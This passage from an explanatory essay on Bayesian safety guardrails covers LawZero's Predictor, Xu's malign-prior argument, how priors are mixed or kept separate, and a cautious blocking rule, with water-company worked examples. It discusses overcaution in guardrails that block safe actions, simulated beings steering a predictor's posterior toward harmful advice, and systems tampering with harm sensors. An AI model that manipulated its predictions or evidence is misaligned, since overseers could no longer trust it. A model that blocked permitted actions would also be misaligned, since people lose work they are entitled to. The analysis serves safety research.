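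Xu illustrates the danger of favoring short descriptions with a programming language in which programmers must type every letter of code ten times, but text in quotation marks only once. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put code from an ordinary language in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it, which loses any safety features of the original language. Similarly, the shortest description of our data might work by describing a universe inhabited by someone else and then locating our data within it.

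There are several reasons to doubt this argument. The beings would have to know which part of their universe serves as output, and they may be unable to learn this from anything they observe. Simulating other universes to learn what to predict would take enormous computation that they could use for other things. Beings with different aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that they could try many possible outputs at once, that some universes may have computation to spare, and that one simple universe might dominate the rest. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives the argument some credence because Solomonoff's method ignores that the predictor is part of the world it predicts, though he still has many reservations.

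No real system can run Solomonoff's prior, so Xu allows that the problem may have no practical relevance. A penalty for slow programs might help, but Levin's version adds only about 100 bits for $10^{30}$ steps, and an honest program that simulated our universe would receive a similar penalty. A review published with Xu's post argues that the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and treats theories as predictions of its own observations. Nobody has demonstrated the attack, and it depends on a long chain of guesses about hypothetical beings. It justifies caution about extremely capable systems with very broad priors, but matters little for a program that searches for equations with ten symbols.

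### How far LawZero's reply goes

In an appendix on the neutrality of the prior, Bengio and colleagues discuss theories that contain malicious agents. They argue that the posterior can include a model of such an agent without having any goals itself. If such a theory came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The theory would also make the system more careful, because a correct description of a malicious agent predicts the harm the agent will do. The remaining danger is that a neural network departs from the posterior and hides risks, which they address with their main theorem.

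This is a good answer when the agent is part of the world the theory describes. If the data suggest that the manufacturer has tampered with the cold-water tests, a theory about the tampering raises the estimated risk and the guardrail blocks the chemical. The main theorem also covers the case where the network fails to match the posterior, as far as the theorem's assumptions hold.

The reply is much weaker against Xu's simulated beings. They are outside the world the theory is supposed to describe, and they choose what the theory predicts. If they want the company to use a toxic chemical, their theory will assign that chemical a low risk. The false estimate is then part of the exact posterior, so a Predictor that reproduces it makes no error by the theorem's measure. Asking for explanations may not help, because many of the answers would come from the same theory.

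The paper also predicts that theories that could support a complicated harmful plan will occupy a small part of the space of models. But under a description-length prior, one short program can outweigh a vast number of long ones. A single program with a prior of $2^{-100}$ outweighs $2^{800}$ programs combined if each has a prior of $2^{-1000}$.

Another requirement in the paper might provide some protection, although the paper doesn't use it for this purpose. Every future event must follow the same causal mechanism as some past event, which rules out a theory with one law for the past and another for the future. However, "whatever the beings decide to output" is a single mechanism that could operate throughout. LawZero's theories are also about statements describing the world, not only one sensor's readings, so the beings might gain less from knowing which sensor to imitate. Whether either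 feature is enough is an open question.

### Mixing several priors

A designer who can't decide between priors can average them. The earlier limit on the loss from a bad prior applies here too. If a prior has a weight of $\lambda$ in the mixture, the mixture's total log loss is at most $\log_2(1/\lambda)$ bits higher than that prior's. For a weight of 0.1, the difference is at most 3.3 bits, regardless of the amount of data. A designer can therefore add a prior to the mixture while making its predictions only very slightly worse.

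Mixing the priors can weaken a warning much more. Suppose the mixture gives 90% to the description-length prior and 10% to the language-model prior. The estimated risk from the chemical is 0.9 × 0.45% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1.3%, so the guardrail narrowly blocks it. If the language-model prior has a weight of only 5%, the estimate falls to 0.9% and the guardrail allows it. The designers no longer have to choose a single prior, but they still have to agree on the weights.

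The weights also change as data arrive. If the language-model prior predicts the company's routine data 10 bits worse than the other prior, its weight falls from 10% to about 0.01% and its warning practically disappears, even if none of the data involved heat. A prior can forecast water demand poorly and still be right about chemicals, so it may be better to mix priors separately for each subject.

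Mixing doesn't defeat Xu's simulated beings either, because a fixed mixture is just another prior that they could study. Xu discusses choosing the underlying computer at random instead, using precise historical details that would take them a lot of computation to simulate. This might remove the advantage they get from concentrating on particular versions of the prior, if they can neither simulate the details with little computation nor cooperate across universes.

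### Keeping the priors separate

The system can update each prior separately and report the range of answers instead of averaging. For the chemical, the range is 0.45% to 9.1%. The guardrail could block the action because the top of the range exceeds the 1% threshold, or refer it to a person because the threshold lies inside the range. Unlike a single estimate of 1.3%, the range shows that the decision depends on the prior.

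Deciding which priors to include is difficult. Suppose the designers start from the 8-bit penalty and allow any prior that changes the odds between the two theories by up to 5 bits in either direction. The estimated risk then runs from 0.11% to 10%. If they allow 100 bits, the modest allowance used earlier for a change of programming language, it runs from 0.1% to 90%. Those are the two theories' own predictions, so the prior no longer narrows the range. To get a useful set, the designers have to exclude some priors, and they need a reason for excluding them.

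New data can narrow the range if they bear on the disagreement. Suppose a warm-water laboratory test reveals the toxin 90% of the time if the heat theory is true, and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time if the plain theory is true. Two clean tests reduce the odds on the heat theory about a hundredfold. The range shrinks to 0.10% to 0.20%, and the chemical passes under either prior. A thousand more cold-water tests would leave the original range unchanged.

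### Blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a rule that doesn't average the theories' predictions at all:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Block the action if any theory on this list puts the risk above the threshold.

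With $\alpha=0.001$ and the description-length prior, the heat theory's 0.39% is enough to keep it on the list. The theory predicts a 90% risk, so the guardrail blocks the chemical that the averaging rule let through. With $\alpha=0.01$, the heat theory drops off the list and the chemical passes.

The rule comes with a guarantee. Let $w$ be the prior of the true theory $\tau^*$, and let $\xi(D)$ be the average probability that all the theories give to data $D$. One divided by the true theory's posterior is $\xi(D)/(w\,P(D\mid\tau^*))$. Averaging this over data drawn from the true theory gives

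$$\sum_D P(D\mid\tau^*)\,\frac{\xi(D)}{w\,P(D\mid\tau^*)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w}$$

which is no higher than where it started. The same holds at every later step. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises to $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$, since otherwise an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point.

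So with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta w$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta w$, the true theory then stays on the list throughout, and the highest risk on the list is at least as high as the true risk:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{list}}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau)$$

This holds even if the observations aren't independent, but the true theory must be one of countably many candidates and have a prior above zero. $\alpha$ must also be small enough, and how small depends on the true theory's prior $w$, which nobody knows. If the heat theory is true and has a prior of 1/257, a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.0002. At $\alpha=0.001$, the guarantee drops to 74%. With the language-model prior of 10%, any $\alpha$ below 0.005 would be enough for 95%. If the true theory had a prior of $2^{-1000}$, $\alpha$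 would have to be so small that the list would include almost any theory that fits the data, including some that predict disaster from turning on a tap. A good prior matters even under the cautious rule, because it lets designers keep the guarantee with a shorter list.

The rule can help when a system might interfere with the evidence of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about actual harm with one about recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well. If a toxin sensor fails, the theory about recorded harm fits better, although it is the wrong one. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to be on the list until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

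The cautious rule also changes what Xu's simulated beings could achieve. Suppose their theory is 10 bits ahead of the true one and assigns the action a 0.1% risk of harm, while the true theory assigns 90%. The weighted average is 0.19%, so an averaging guardrail allows the action. The cautious rule blocks it if $\alpha$ is 0.0005, because adding a theory that predicts low risk can't lower the highest risk among the theories considered. But if the beings' theory is 30 bits ahead, $\alpha$ would have to be below a billionth. The beings could also get other actions blocked by predicting harm from every action except the one they wanted.

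### The price in false alarms

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions with known features and received a reward that depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values. All 1,024 possible lists had equal prior probability. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

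When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the true list, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, where the agent can do very little. With larger values, the guardrail overestimated risk more often than guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%.

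The water company's choices show where the false alarms come from. Suppose it is considering 1,000 chemicals, each with its own plain theory and heat theory, and again has only cold-water tests. The heat theories differ in length and in how familiar they are:

| Number of chemicals | Extra bits for the heat theory | Description-length prior | Language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5.9% | 10% |
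| 180 | 8 | 0.39% | 10% |
| 800 | 12 | 0.024% | 2% |

A chemical is dangerous if its heat theory is true. The number of dangerous chemicals that get through depends on which prior is calibrated:

| Rule, with a 1% threshold | Blocked | Dangerous and let through, if the description-length prior is calibrated | Dangerous and let through, if the language-model prior is calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
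| Average under the description-length prior | 20 | 0.9 | 34 |
| Mixture, 90% description length and 10% language model | 200 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Cautious rule on the description-length prior, $\alpha=0.001$ | 200 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Highest answer from the two priors | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the description-length prior is calibrated, only about two of the 1,000 chemicals are dangerous, and nearly everything any rule blocks is a false alarm. The expected ratio of false alarms to dangerous chemicals is 16 to 1 among the first 20 blocked, 256 to 1 among the next 180, and 4,096 to 1 among the last 800. Each extra bit of penalty on a heat theory doubles this ratio. If the language-model prior is calibrated instead, 36 chemicals are dangerous. The ratio is then only 9 to 1 among those 180 and 49 to 1 among the last 800, which many people would accept to avoid a poisoning.

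Blocking can also cause harm. A water company that rejects all 1,000 chemicals may leave dangerous bacteria in its pipes. According to the 2026 safety argument, which assumes that withholding an answer is the safer option, cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. Bengio and colleagues listed overcaution as an open problem in 2024, since some simple theories may keep predicting harm from safe actions however much data arrives. They suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system. Warm-water tests would serve the same purpose for the water company, which could start with the chemicals on which the two priors disagree most. But laboratory tests can't help with a theory that predicts harm only when the whole city uses the chemical.
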